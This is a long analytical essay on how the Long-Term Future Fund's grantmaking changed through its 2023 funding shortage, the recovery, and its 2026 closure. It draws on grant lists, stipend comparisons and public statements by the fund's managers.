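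Projects on other kinds of catastrophe nearly disappeared. In the first period, the managers funded a book about nuclear strikes, research on whether humanity could still reach the stars after a disaster, and a researcher working on civilisational resilience. The last clear example on either list is a $16,000 grant from June 2023 for a wiki about rebuilding technology after a collapse. An unsuccessful applicant later complained, in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, that they could find no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity, although they knew of several people who had applied. The range of subjects narrowed, but this doesn't necessarily show a move away from speculative work, since a wiki of practical instructions isn't especially speculative, though its benefits may be a long way off.

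### Before, during and after the worst months

Comparing the two reports mixes several stages of the shortage. The first report includes the months after FTX collapsed, when the funding bar had already risen once, and the second runs well into the recovery. Most entries have an award month, so the stages can be separated. The table below leaves out the six grants that appear only as write-ups in the second report, because they have no exact month.

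| Award dates | Published grants | Conceptual | Interpretability | Upskilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2022, before the bar rose | 164 | 10 (6%) | 5 (3%) | 34 (21%) |
| November 2022 to June 2023, after the first rise | 120 | 15 (13%) | 11 (9%) | 36 (30%) |
| July to September 2023, worst of the shortage | 25 | 0 | 5 (20%) | 6 (24%) |
| October 2023 to April 2024, recovery | 74 | 8 (11%) | 18 (24%) | 7 (9%) |

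Conceptual research doubled its share after November 2022, despite the first rise in the bar, and the fund made some of its boldest grants in those months. In April 2023, for instance, the managers approved $220,000 for a year of work by Alexander Turner, mainly on shard theory, an account of how training rewards shape an AI system's values. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had never been very excited by Turner's research directions but ranked Turner's grants among the fund's best of recent years. Turner kept producing insights in areas that Habryka had expected to be fruitless, and Habryka thought it more important to reward work that showed a funder to be partly wrong than work with predictable effects.

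None of the 25 published grants from July to September 2023 was conceptual, compared with 12% in the periods just before and after. If the true rate had still been 12%, the chance of seeing no conceptual grants among 25 would have been about 4%. This is the best sign in the grant records that the cash shortage reduced funding for conceptual work.

This is weak evidence, though, because none of the 41 published grants the fund made in June and July 2022, when money was plentiful, was conceptual either. One July 2023 grant, $19,248 to Viktor Rehnberg for finding ways to reduce the risks from learned optimisation (roughly, AI systems that develop their own goals during training), might reasonably count as theory. The managers also awarded $90,000 that month for clearly speculative experiments on whether groups of people could think together well enough to speed up alignment research.

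Award dates are only a rough guide to when the managers approved grants. They had approved $98,000 for Palisade Research, a new organisation studying dangerous AI capabilities, by the time Bergal and colleagues wrote about it, but the grant appears under July 2023 on the second list. Bergal and colleagues also reported spending about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, but the published grants for May total only $221,000.

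Awards rose from 8 in September to 19 in October, which is consistent with the managers releasing grants they had put on hold. Two of October's three conceptual grants paid for research already finished. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received $14,880 for past work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people or machines optimise for it. Some theoretical work therefore continued over the summer without the LTFF's money, and the gap in awards may partly be a delay in funding.

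Paying for finished research also removes most of the funder's risk. A general move to retroactive grants would have been a real retreat from speculation, but the managers' other grants during the recovery don't look like a retreat. In November they funded a year of Cole Wyeth's PhD on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent, and in January they awarded Wentworth's large stipend.

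Upskilling grants, by contrast, had their highest share just before the cash ran low, at 9 of 23 grants in May and June 2023, and their lowest after money returned. If scarcity had been the only reason for rejecting beginners, their share should have recovered with the budget. The managers may have kept habits they had formed in the summer, but the shift toward applicants who already had some training is a simpler explanation. At least 15 published grants in the second period continued work from MATS (formerly SERI MATS), compared with 7 on the first list, even though that list is twice as long.

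### Logan Smith's changing project

Interpretability grew faster than any other category, and one of its grants shows why a short stipend may be a long-term bet. The LTFF had been paying Logan Smith, an independent researcher, $40,000 every six months for two years. Three of these payments are on the public lists. The January 2022 payment was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, the September 2022 payment was for shard theory, and the October 2023 payment was for sparse autoencoders. Sorted by description, they fall under other technical work, conceptual research and interpretability, respectively.

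Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then check whether each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Smith and colleagues used this method to find features in language models that people could readily interpret. Hoagy Cunningham, their paper's first author, also received LTFF money. Cunningham's earlier stipend, from October 2022, was for work on preventing AI systems from hiding messages in their internal representations.

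Zhang, who wrote up the grant but is not an expert in the field, thought that work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read an early draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that both groups had published at about the same time but only Anthropic had given enough evidence to persuade others to build on the method. Zhang found this argument plausible but not overwhelming, and later told a commenter that the critic didn't work at Anthropic. Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

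Even on the critic's view, the fund had supported people who reached an important method at about the same time as a well-financed company. Nobody could have predicted that from the January 2022 application, which was about something else. Whoever approved it was betting on Smith, and the result came well over a year later, although no single stipend covered more than six months. The October 2023 renewal was less speculative because the managers were extending a project already under way.

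### A higher bar for interpretability

The fund also raised its standard for grants in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Zhang and colleagues announced the change, which they called mild to moderate, in their report on grants up to March 2024. They explained that other organisations had begun to fund the work and hire people for it, largely because of recent advances, some of them by LTFF grantees. They wanted to encourage technical research on other approaches, but said they were still broadly optimistic about the field.

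The managers raised the bar for this one field because other funders had more money, whereas after FTX collapsed they had raised it for everyone because other funders had less. In both cases they considered what would go unfunded without them. The more recent decision didn't depend on how much money the LTFF itself had.

Whether interpretability's growing share made the fund bolder depends on how speculative that work was. Matthew Gray, who evaluated a $195,000 grant in March 2023 to start an interpretability organisation called Leap Laboratories, thought a main advantage of the field was that others could easily check and repeat its results. If most managers agreed, the growth could be a move toward work that is easier to judge, which is one way a cautious fund would change. But interpretability's share had already tripled, from 3% to 9%, between the first two stages in the table, before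 the fund's own money ran low.

Research that is easy to check may still fail to make AI safer. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated a $167,480 grant for a team looking for signs of dishonesty inside AI models, did not expect the method to get far toward a full solution to alignment. Larsen thought the method might slightly improve monitoring, and recommended the grant partly because of two references, since none of the four researchers had an established record. Sviatoslav Chalnev's $40,000 stipend for interpretability in April 2024 had the stated aim of adding more speculative ideas to alignment research.

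The field's largest hope, to reverse-engineer whole networks, was distant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team, one of the field's leading teams, later shifted its priority from this goal toward problems where researchers can measure their progress. The 27 interpretability grants therefore can't all be counted as safe.

The grant lists show no sign of the stricter standard by April 2024. Six of the 27 awards dated March and April were for interpretability, including $275,000 for a research platform, the largest published grant of the second period. The managers may have approved some of these before they changed the standard.

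### Grants whose value was hard to measure

Some work is speculative because its results are hard to measure, even afterwards. The $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which was contested and passed by a vote, tested how the fund treated such work. Stipends equal to one and a quarter full-time jobs made up $66,000 of the grant, and the rest was for software, web domains and other costs. The organisation ran or helped with about 15 projects, including a map of the AI safety field and a site that answers newcomers' questions. Bryce Robertson was already working on them full-time as a volunteer and wanted to be paid.

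Habryka supported the grant without being particularly enthusiastic about any one project. He had heard from many people the organisation had helped, and thought that good infrastructure work often consists of support too scattered to show up in measurable results. For example, one member helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles's AI safety videos.

The fund also renewed its support for Miles himself with $121,575, although his channel had released no new videos in the previous year. The managers relied on his record. A typical video drew 100,000–200,000 views, and technical researchers were pleased with how he presented their ideas. The managers were less sure about his other projects, such as private advice to researchers, but the principal investigator still thought these were worth much more than the fund's marginal grants.

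The fund made a third grant, of $40,680, toward Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, although some managers were sceptical of the proposed research. The aim was to develop a promising person, so the research plan mattered less. Mukobi later published several papers, graduated early and didn't need all of the money.

Zhang chose these grants for the report because they were interesting, and warned that they did not represent the average grant. They show that a project without measurable results could still get funding, but not how many similar projects went unfunded.

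### The same researchers before and after

Comparing grants to people who received money in both periods is one way to allow for changes in the applicant pool. Seven individuals or pairs appear on both lists with AI safety research stipends of a stated length. If a recipient had several, the table uses the latest from the first period and the earliest from the second.

| Recipient | First period | Second period | Monthly rate per person |
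|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $180,000 for 12 months | $200,000 for 12 months | $15,000, then $16,700 |
| Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin | $72,560 for 6 months | $64,002 for 4 months | $6,000, then $8,000 |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $32,000 for 4 months | $43,159 for 6 months | $8,000, then $7,200 |
| Samuel Brown | $47,074 for 6 months | $82,298 for 12 months | $7,800, then $6,900 |
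| David Udell | $100,000 for 12 months | $80,000 for 12 months | $8,300, then $6,700 |
| Garrett Baker | $96,000 for 12 months | $17,500 for 3 months | $8,000, then $5,800 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $50,000 for 6 months | $71,695 for 12 months | $8,300, then $6,000 |

Five of the seven rates fell, by between 10% and 28%, in line with Habryka's suggestion that the fund might have to cut stipends. However, the sample is small, and some of the amounts include computing costs or reflect what the person asked for. In addition, Brown's second stipend and the one for Bushnaq and Griffin date from May 2023, before the worst of the shortage.

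The two clearly theoretical projects in this group, Wentworth's and the pair's work on modularity, were the only ones whose rates rose. Wentworth's project did move closer to practice, at least as described. The 2022 description mentions only applications of natural abstraction, while the 2024 description includes building products to test the theory.

Grants for theory could also become shorter even though the research took just as long. Baker's first stipend funded a year of alignment research. The second funded three months of work on singular learning theory, which nobody expected to be finished in that time. A researcher with such a short grant has to apply again almost immediately.

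Logan Strohl's work had perhaps the longest time horizon of any on the two lists. In May 2022 the fund gave Strohl $80,000 to develop a way of reasoning based on patient, direct observation, and in January 2024 it gave another $80,000 for materials to teach the method. The hope was that these skills would help people make the conceptual breakthroughs that alignment may need. At about the time of the second grant, the fund was accepting fewer than a quarter of the applications it reviewed.

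The fund's managers had already approved an earlier grant to everyone in this comparison, an advantage that a theorist applying for the first time in August 2023 would not have had. The lists omit rejected applicants, and the fund did not publish acceptance rates for each type of work, so 10 conceptual grants could have come from 12 applications or from 100.

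## What managers, applicants and critics said

The managers talked publicly about what they were trying to protect when money was short, mostly in late August and early September 2023. They were also asking readers for donations at the time, which gave them a reason to praise the projects they couldn't afford. Their statements are therefore most credible where they didn't help the appeal.

### Almost everything for alignment

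In the September question session, a reader wanted to be sure that whoever read their application took AI safety much more seriously than other threats to humanity's survival. One manager said they did, and thought some or most colleagues probably did too. Zhang guessed that all of them did, because nobody had objected to a recent decision to reserve nearly all of the fund's limited money for alignment grants.

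Zhang mentioned the decision only as evidence of what colleagues believed, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But the other managers' silence is weaker evidence than stated agreement, because some may have let the decision pass without much thought. Habryka wrote in the same session that applications had overwhelmed the managers for months and left them little time to discuss grants. The decision was also either temporary or incomplete, since biosecurity's small share of the published grants did not fall after April 2023.

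Zhang described the decision as a choice between causes, not between quick and slow work. Alignment research includes experiments that take a few months as well as theory like Wentworth's, which may not pay off for decades. The decision put both ahead of, for example, a biosecurity conference that might be useful within a few years. In the autumn, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* asked for someone who would keep the fund working on hard problems such as alignment and preserve "a focus on longer-term impact". Job advertisements can state ideals that an organisation doesn't follow, but managers who had decided to fund quick results would probably have written a different one.

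A commenter asked about organisations that try to help non-humans in the far future, such as by studying digital sentience or how to widen people's moral concern. Zhang did not know what most of them did day to day, but could imagine their projects competing with the fund's other grants, especially if the fund lowered its bar to where Zhang thought it should be. Parikh had said much the same about digital sentience. Both had a reason to tell donors that more money would widen the fund's range, and Zhang had a small conflict of interest with one of the groups. Zhang also doubted that the fund often received competitive applications of this kind, if it ever had, so the shortage may have cut few such grants.

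In August, Zhang had told a sceptical donor that relatively few of the fund's grants depended on longtermism as a philosophy. But Zhang said many were probably worth the money only if there was a real chance of an AI or biotechnology catastrophe in the next 20 to 100 years, a range that leaves time for slow research.

Fundraising may also have favoured AI. Linch and calebp wrote in their appeal that EA Funds was considering a separate fund for donors who cared about AI safety but not about effective altruism or longtermism. A donor who gave less than $10,000 a year replied that they would be very interested in such a fund.

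The fund's managers had few figures to guide a choice between causes. When a reader of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked how the money was divided between causes, a manager had no good breakdown and did not know what fraction of applications outside AI and biosecurity succeeded. The same manager guessed that colleagues made explicit cost-benefit estimates for only 5–20% of grants. The preference for alignment probably reflected a general judgment about which risks mattered most rather than a comparison of the applications they had.

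### What the managers disagreed about

Nobody objected to the decision, but the managers did not fully agree about biosecurity. In Linch's question session, Eth said that the LTFF had historically funded too many biosecurity projects and had not prioritized AI enough. Parikh replied that most of those grants dated from before the FTX collapse, when funding was much easier to get, and thought the fund should still support outstanding biosecurity work. Eth accepted the point about timing but still tended to vote lower on biosecurity than colleagues. Zhang's estimates varied less between kinds of project, and Zhang wondered whether they yet reflected the new funding situation.

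The team had no biosecurity expert who would naturally have defended the field in this exchange. The dispute was about a small part of the budget, as the published biosecurity grants from January 2022 to April 2023 came to roughly $300,000. The managers may have disagreed more than they said, because Parikh warned that criticising particular applications could look like "punching down" and make people afraid to apply.

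They disagreed more clearly about beginners. In a reply to Chan under the LessWrong copy of the appeal, Zhang wrote that if donations brought the bar back to about its early 2023 level, the fund should again pay fairly talented people to study or retrain. Zhang considered these grants quite cost-effective but suspected that Chan, and perhaps Habryka, would rather fund almost any moderately good research first. Zhang also conceded that beginners were more likely than established researchers to end up making AI more powerful. This concession was probably sincere, because it was awkward to make in a discussion that had begun with a donor's fear of that outcome.

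Zhang's comment is the most direct evidence that a manager thought the shortage had hurt upskilling grants. However, their share of all grants fell further after funding recovered, either because Zhang's colleagues prevailed or because better-prepared applicants received grants instead.

When asked which grants were most controversial, Habryka suggested those likely to bring bad publicity and those meant to help people reason better, as opposed to solving technical problems or gaining resources for the field. He stressed that this was partly a guess, since the managers had few occasions to disagree. Habryka also ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and may have been more aware than others of colleagues' doubts about work on reasoning.

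Training in reasoning is speculative even by the fund's standards, because it is hard to tell whether someone has learned to think better, and harder still to tell whether this made a catastrophe less likely. Yet the managers funded the experiments on group thinking when money was very short and renewed Strohl's support the following January, so their disagreement evidently didn't prevent such grants.

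Zhang said managers also often disagreed about projects that excited one of them but seemed useless for reducing risk to others, projects with great potential but serious warning signs, and good applicants who wanted unusually high pay. The fund normally offered about 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere, which for a PhD student in computer science might be far more than other students received. In such cases, some managers cared most about the expected benefit, and others about fairness to other grantees or the customs of the applicant's field. No manager who answered these questions mentioned how long a project would take to produce benefits as a common source of disagreement.

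### Whether alignment research still had time

Greg Colbourn, a commenter who was funding campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), asked the managers when they thought there would be a 10% chance that AGI existed. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Eth had not thought much about that date but put it less than ten years away. Eth also gave a median estimate of about 15 years for AGI and put the chance of disaster at around 30%.

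Colbourn asked Eth to remember this when making grants. Eth replied that moving the 10% date by a few years was unlikely to change the fund's decisions, although knowing for certain which year AGI would arrive would affect some of them. Colbourn thought the date mattered a great deal if it was 2023 or 2024, because the field could then no longer rely on alignment research to produce results in time, and most of the money should go toward a moratorium.

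A rough calculation helps show how much depends on the size of the change. Suppose a project is useful only if it finishes before AGI, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

| Assumption about AGI | Two-year project finishes in time | Ten-year project finishes in time | How much more valuable the ten-year project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 15 years | 91% | 63% | 1.4 times |
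| Median of 12 years | 89% | 56% | 1.6 times |
| 10% chance every year | 81% | 35% | 2.3 times |

Eth was right about small changes in the AGI forecast. Shortening the median from 15 years to 12 makes little difference, especially since the managers scored applications only roughly. But a 10% chance of AGI every year, which is close to Colbourn's case, would rule out many slow projects, so Colbourn was right about large changes.

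Following Colbourn's argument would have taken money away from both fast and slow alignment research, so it was not really a case for favouring the fast kind. Zhang asked for examples of grants the fund should have made. Colbourn didn't know who had applied but named several organisations, including PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy, which the guest manager Larsen ran. Colbourn also acknowledged that the fund might lack applications.

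Chan had moved from technical research to AI governance and was happy to fund projects that would give alignment research more time. Chan had already done so as an evaluator for another funder, Lightspeed Grants, but said that the LTFF did little to seek out projects and depended on what people sent in. Parikh was unsure whether campaigns for a halt to AI development would help or do harm, because computing power could keep accumulating during a halt and AI might then advance suddenly once it ended. Colbourn answered that a lasting taboo, like the one against human cloning, would prevent this.

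Zhang raised a legal difficulty elsewhere in the session. As Zhang understood it, the LTFF might not be allowed to fund campaigns for legislation because it was part of a larger charity. If so, it could not have followed much of Colbourn's advice even with a full budget.

### Where unfunded applicants could go

A speculative project that the LTFF rejected could still go ahead if another funder paid for it, and Open Philanthropy was the obvious one to try. One commenter asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding grants that Habryka considered among the best he had seen. Bergal thought Habryka mostly meant direct research on AI safety, for which Open Philanthropy had no open applications at the time. It still funded researchers it found in other ways, and Bergal thought it might support some of the participants in MATS. The lack of open applications helps explain why only around 10% of the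 LTFF's higher-rated applicants, by Bergal's estimate, had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

Lack of staff was another obstacle. Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy working full-time on technical AI safety grants. Bergal warned readers not to assume a project was a poor use of money just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Habryka expected that if all the LTFF's grantees applied there, most would either wait many months or quickly hear that nobody had time to evaluate them.

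The LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, but this helped less than outsiders might have expected. Parikh believed that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but couldn't afford to fund. The two organisations were working out a way to share some of these applications, though Open Philanthropy would be free to ignore them. In August, EA Funds had predicted that it would have to reject promising projects that were good enough for other funders. Some could therefore go unfunded only because nobody else had time to read the application.

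Lightspeed Grants seemed better suited to unusual ideas. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran it, largely with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* asked for projects with a chance of substantially changing humanity's future. Applicants who could not wait for the main round could request a faster "venture grant", which participants in a Survival and Flourishing Fund programme would pay from money they already controlled.

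Lightspeed had originally planned to give away $5 million, but about 600 applicants asked it for roughly $150 million, so it could meet around 3% of the demand. Its 6 July deadline had also passed by the time the LTFF appealed for donations. According to Zhang, the two funders shared some applicants and evaluators, so people who applied to both did not always get a fresh opinion from the second.

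Manifund gave individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to distribute, about $2 million in total that year. One regrantor responded to the LTFF's appeal by offering to look at some of the LTFF's unfunded applications. Zhang thought Manifund probably replied to applicants faster than the LTFF, but that it was too soon to judge Manifund's or Lightspeed's grants.

The shortage did not affect every funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was much larger, gave about $21 million in the first half of 2023, compared with roughly $18 million in all of 2022. Zhang called its grants rather high in variance. Some seemed bad to Zhang, who had seen little evidence of extra successes to make up for them. Zhang was rating a competitor while raising money, which is a reason to discount the verdict. Zhang's reasoning is more informative, because it rests on the usual argument for hits-based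 giving, that risk is worthwhile only if it brings more large successes.

Other people suggested ways to match rejected applicants with donors. A commenter, Mckiev, wanted the LTFF to publish the applications it would have funded with more money, along with their scores, so that anyone could fund them. Parikh asked whether disguised examples would be enough. Mckiev wanted real ones, because the LTFF's endorsement would help donors who couldn't evaluate a project themselves. Donors could not identify the applicants from the near misses that the fund published in November. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* later noted that many other funders also required a long track record, which beginners did not have.

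Chan guessed on LessWrong that Anthropic was gaining researchers because the LTFF lacked money. Chan knew of people who wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety and so were interviewing for Anthropic teams that make AI more capable. Chan had also wanted to fund some applicants but couldn't, and thought a good fraction of them would be much less likely to join a leading AI company if they got a grant.

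Chan had evaluated more of the fund's recent AI safety applications than anyone else and had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December, so Chan made the claim knowing both the applicants and the alternative. Chan was also answering a donor who feared that the fund was helping AI companies, and arguing that a lack of donations helped them more suited the appeal. Zhang seems to have shared this worry, since Zhang's advice to rejected applicants included a plea not to work on making AI more capable at one of those companies.

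An applicant gave a similar account in response to Wentworth's July 2023 post *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*. After failing to find a job or a grant in alignment, this person had ended up at a company doing AI capabilities research. Someone in the discussion wondered whether the weak market for programmers was to blame. One case is not enough to establish Chan's claim, but it is consistent with it. If the claim is true, rejecting an unproven researcher could do some harm as well as forgo a possible success.

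### Criticisms from donors

Wentworth argued in a post that alignment grantmakers had recently gone from having too few good projects to having too little money. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, and Wentworth, as an LTFF grantee, had an interest in the matter. The fund had started July with about a month of reserves. A manager confirmed that it could use donations but suggested that prospective donors wait for several posts the fund was preparing.

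This slow start annoyed at least one possible donor. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* came from someone deciding between doing alignment research and earning money to donate. They had asked several people in the field for advice, and none had mentioned a serious lack of funding. They got the general impression that the trouble after FTX was probably temporary. The public appeal came at the end of August, so donors may have missed several weeks when their money would have been unusually valuable.

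Another donor wrote in August that the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund had long looked to them like a slush fund that insiders gave out to their friends. They later added that this impression might be out of date, that they were sceptical of longtermism, and that they may have been unfair to treat the two funds alike. Zhang asked them to name a pandemic-related grant that the LTFF should not have made, or one it had wrongly rejected. The donor offered to talk privately but did not want to dispute individual grants in public. Most of their complaints about particular kinds of grants concerned the Infrastructure Fund, especially its payments to student organisers.

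The accusation of favouritism included no evidence about any particular LTFF grant. But the worry behind it was reasonable, given how many applicants came through the effective altruism community and what Kagan had said about personal networks. Linch and calebp argued in the appeal that open applications allowed the funds to use "formal channels rather than informal networks". Open applications can bring in people the managers don't know, but the managers still have to decide whose references to trust, which matters most for research they can't assess themselves, such as Kosoy's.

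The managers acknowledged that they drew on a narrow group. Eth wanted more ways into alignment research for academics put off by effective altruism or the culture of LessWrong. Zhang hoped for more applicants from outside western Europe and the English-speaking countries, and said the fund had received few relevant applications from developing countries. If few outsiders apply, a fund can end up paying people in its own circle even if it never favours a friend. The LTFF did not publish acceptance rates for similar proposals from insiders and outsiders, which would be needed to tell whether it favoured insiders.

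Donors also wanted to know what earlier grants had achieved. Someone who knew several potential donors asked the LTFF to compare its results with its past promises, and a manager replied that a report on the previous year's grants was coming. In September, Zhang said that good funders would estimate the value of their grants in detail and carefully review old ones, but that funders in effective altruism weren't very competent. Linch and calebp said that outside investigators were beginning such a review. Until it was done, the managers had little systematic evidence on whether speculative or safe grants had done better, and so little to guide them in choosing which kind to cut.

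The most serious objection was that the money might do harm. Sapphire, the LessWrong user who had held back a large donation for this reason, pointed to people in the appeal with ties to Anthropic. Chan replied that when people from the AI safety community had made AI more powerful, they had nearly always done so deliberately, and rarely as an accidental result of safety research. Eth listed many ways a promising grant could backfire. For instance, research that makes AI slightly safer might encourage a company to build something more dangerous. Eth still thought funding such work was better than not funding it.

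Habryka was much less reassuring. He found the worry plausible and thought that AI companies and people close to them had captured much of the field to increase their own influence. He tried to counteract this in his own evaluations, but by then those were only a small minority of the LTFF's.

During a fundraising appeal, Zhang told sapphire, a potential donor, that nobody could be very confident, perhaps not even 60 or 70% sure, that an attempt to improve the far future would do more good than harm. This suggests that the managers were not waiting for near-certainty before they spent scarce money. Fear of doing harm could still count against unfamiliar projects, because their side effects are harder to foresee.

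## What happened after the money returned

If the shortage had made the LTFF's managers cautious, more money should have made them bolder again. Comparing their grants before and after the money returned tests this only roughly, because between 2024 and 2026 AI advanced quickly, other funders entered the field and the fund's host organisation changed. The first few months after the money returned are the most informative, since little apart from the budget had changed by then.

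### How far the bar came down

By the spring of 2024, the funding bar had returned to about its early 2023 level of 2.5, according to Zhang and colleagues. Donations had reversed the increases that resulted from the LTFF's own lack of cash, but not the earlier increase from 2.0 after FTX collapsed.

Because the bar was lower, Zhang and colleagues also told donors to read the near misses that Parikh had published in November 2023 as examples of grants the fund would narrowly accept over the next few months. Two of the ten were the expensive theoretical projects on singular learning theory. If that forecast held, some slow research that was rejected in the autumn would have been funded in the spring with the same application, which suggests that the rejections were due to the budget rather than a loss of patience with theory. But the examples were disguised, and managers with a little more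 money might have funded the eight cheaper projects first.

Grants to beginners did not recover in the same way. The share of published awards that went to upskilling kept falling as the money returned, and Zhang gave a likely reason later in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues expected the funding bar to be steadier than in 2023, but to depend more on individual donors than it had in 2022 and earlier. They hoped to find institutions and larger donors who would help them build reserves. So the managers had money again, but their funding was not very secure, and they still needed successes they could describe to the public.

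### A separate fund for AI

Members of the LTFF's team also opened a second fund, for donors who cared only about AI. They announced the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) on 27 December 2023, to support technical safety research, policy, and training for new people in both. The team had wanted to finish preparing first, but opened the fund early so that donors could give before the US tax year ended. It asked supporters not to link to the website publicly yet.

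The new fund's criteria favoured applicants with a good record and a clear account of how their work would reduce the risk. These criteria could count against speculative projects, but the fund would consider people with no experience in AI safety if they showed other signs of promise, and projects with a vaguer case if they seemed valuable enough. It also adopted hits-based giving and counted what a grant might teach other funders as a benefit. The team's example was the LTFF's first grant to Robert Miles, made partly to find out whether technical videos for the public were worthwhile, which other funders doubted at the time.

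On paper, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund had a narrower scope than the LTFF but was no more cautious. A donor who switched to it from the LTFF would have taken money away from work on nuclear war or the collapse of civilisation, whether the projects were safe or risky.

### Zhang's case for the LTFF in 2024

In December 2024 Zhang argued that the LTFF should continue because no other organisation did all of its jobs. Most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Schmidt Futures' new programme for the science of AI safety excluded research on catastrophic risks. Manifund took small projects, but it could not promise that a funder would look at any given application, and it published every one, which didn't suit applicants who needed to explain something private. Other funders were afraid of bad publicity.

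Zhang wrote that the LTFF would read any proposal with a plausible case, and could back "weirder" projects that others found too risky or unconventional. It also tolerated more risk to its public image than most funders. With enough money, the managers hoped to seek out projects themselves, for example in AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. Zhang also wanted the fund to take over good work that Open Philanthropy had recently abandoned for reasons other than its expected impact.

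Zhang was raising money at the time and did not say how many unusual projects the fund had backed. The borderline grants from the month before were mostly conventional, but unusual projects might have scored well above the funding threshold.

The budget Zhang described was small for a fund that expected most of its bets to fail. At a typical stipend of about $100,000, $1 million pays for ten person-years of work. Zhang estimated that an equal split would support 5–10 people in training and 2–5 full-time independent researchers. If each of five researchers had a 5% chance of a great success, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Zhang called this budget a minimum viable scale and thought it was arguably too small.

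Zhang expected the LTFF to keep moving away from funding people at the start of their careers as others took over their training. BlueDot Impact ran introductory courses on AI safety and pandemics, and companies, universities and governments had begun to hire junior researchers and train them on the job.

Zhang admitted that living on a grant was often quite a poor experience, and thought that trainees gained a lot from having mentors and an organisation. On that view, stipends for studying alone had become a worse use of money, and funders should have awarded fewer of them, whatever their budget. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a lasting fear of scarcity.

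A less flattering description of this change is that the managers let another organisation take the biggest risk, and funded people after they had completed MATS, when part of the result was known. The field may have taken as many chances on unknown people as before, but the LTFF took fewer, and people whom no programme would admit had lost one of the few places they could apply.

One reader asked why the LTFF didn't leave all early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and explore what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. That change would have made the LTFF's grants more speculative while reducing its support for beginners, so a fall in upskilling grants doesn't by itself show that the fund became more cautious.

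### Back at the Centre for Effective Altruism

In early 2024 EA Funds was preparing to leave Effective Ventures, its legal host. By mid-2025 it had rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Loïc Watine, formerly the chief research and policy officer of the development charity Innovations for Poverty Action, became director of EA Funds in January 2026. Within three months Watine concluded that each fund needed a full-time leader. Some applicants had waited too long for decisions, and EA Funds had put too little effort into raising money.

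Watine pointed to the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the four funds, whose annual donations had grown from roughly $3 million to $10 million in just over a year with full-time leadership. The two funds drew on different donors, so the LTFF could not have counted on similar growth. But the comparison supports Parikh's earlier admission of neglecting donors, and suggests that understaffing contributed to the 2023 funding shortage.

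By the spring of 2026, EA Funds was recruiting full-time staff to handle all its grants on catastrophic risks and to write a new strategy. The LTFF was still open but had no full-time chair yet.

### Closing with money left

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure and the launch of its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day. The EA Forum's topic page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the launch to 11 August 2026.

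The LTFF still had about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave the new fund about $0.9 million to start with. Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says one advantage of this division was that the managers could spend what was left without lowering their bar much.

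The LTFF's final balance would have covered about six and a half months of grants at the average rate of May 2023 to March 2024, so lack of money did not end the fund. In 2023 the managers' policy had been to pay out donations within months, so the unspent money may mean that by the end they lacked time, or projects above the funding bar, more than cash.

Parikh's reasons for leaving, which other managers did not necessarily share, included the growth in AI safety funding. When the LTFF opened in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026, several funders were making many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, and others wanted to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Another reason was that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors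 can fund projects together.

Another reason was that Parikh thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with research and with running organisations to form deep views, which made it hard for them to believe in promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. Parikh also thought past commitments made it hard for them to change course. The LTFF had tried to avoid this by relying on people who did research or ran organisations and made grants on the side.

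Watine had drawn almost the opposite lesson from the same fund, and Kagan had argued years earlier that a lack of time made the managers less ambitious. Both sides may be right about different applications. A working researcher can see at once that an unfamiliar piece of theory is worth a speculative grant, but deciding whether to back an unknown founder with a large budget takes many calls and references, and a manager with five hours a week may never finish. Parikh accepted that dedicated staff were better at getting through small grants, which made up most of the LTFF's grants.

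### Legal and reputational limits

Parikh's last reason is the most direct admission by any manager that caution had affected the fund's choices, though this caution did not come from a lack of money. CEA could easily make most of the LTFF's grants, but a meaningful share of those that most excited Parikh were legally complicated or might have damaged the reputation of CEA or effective altruism. Parikh's examples were grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh described gradually "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

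Parikh had little reason to invent this problem. The notice praised the new fund, which would also belong to CEA, and called the restrictions a reasonable choice for CEA. Parikh was about to advise the new fund, which was, if anything, a reason to play the problem down.

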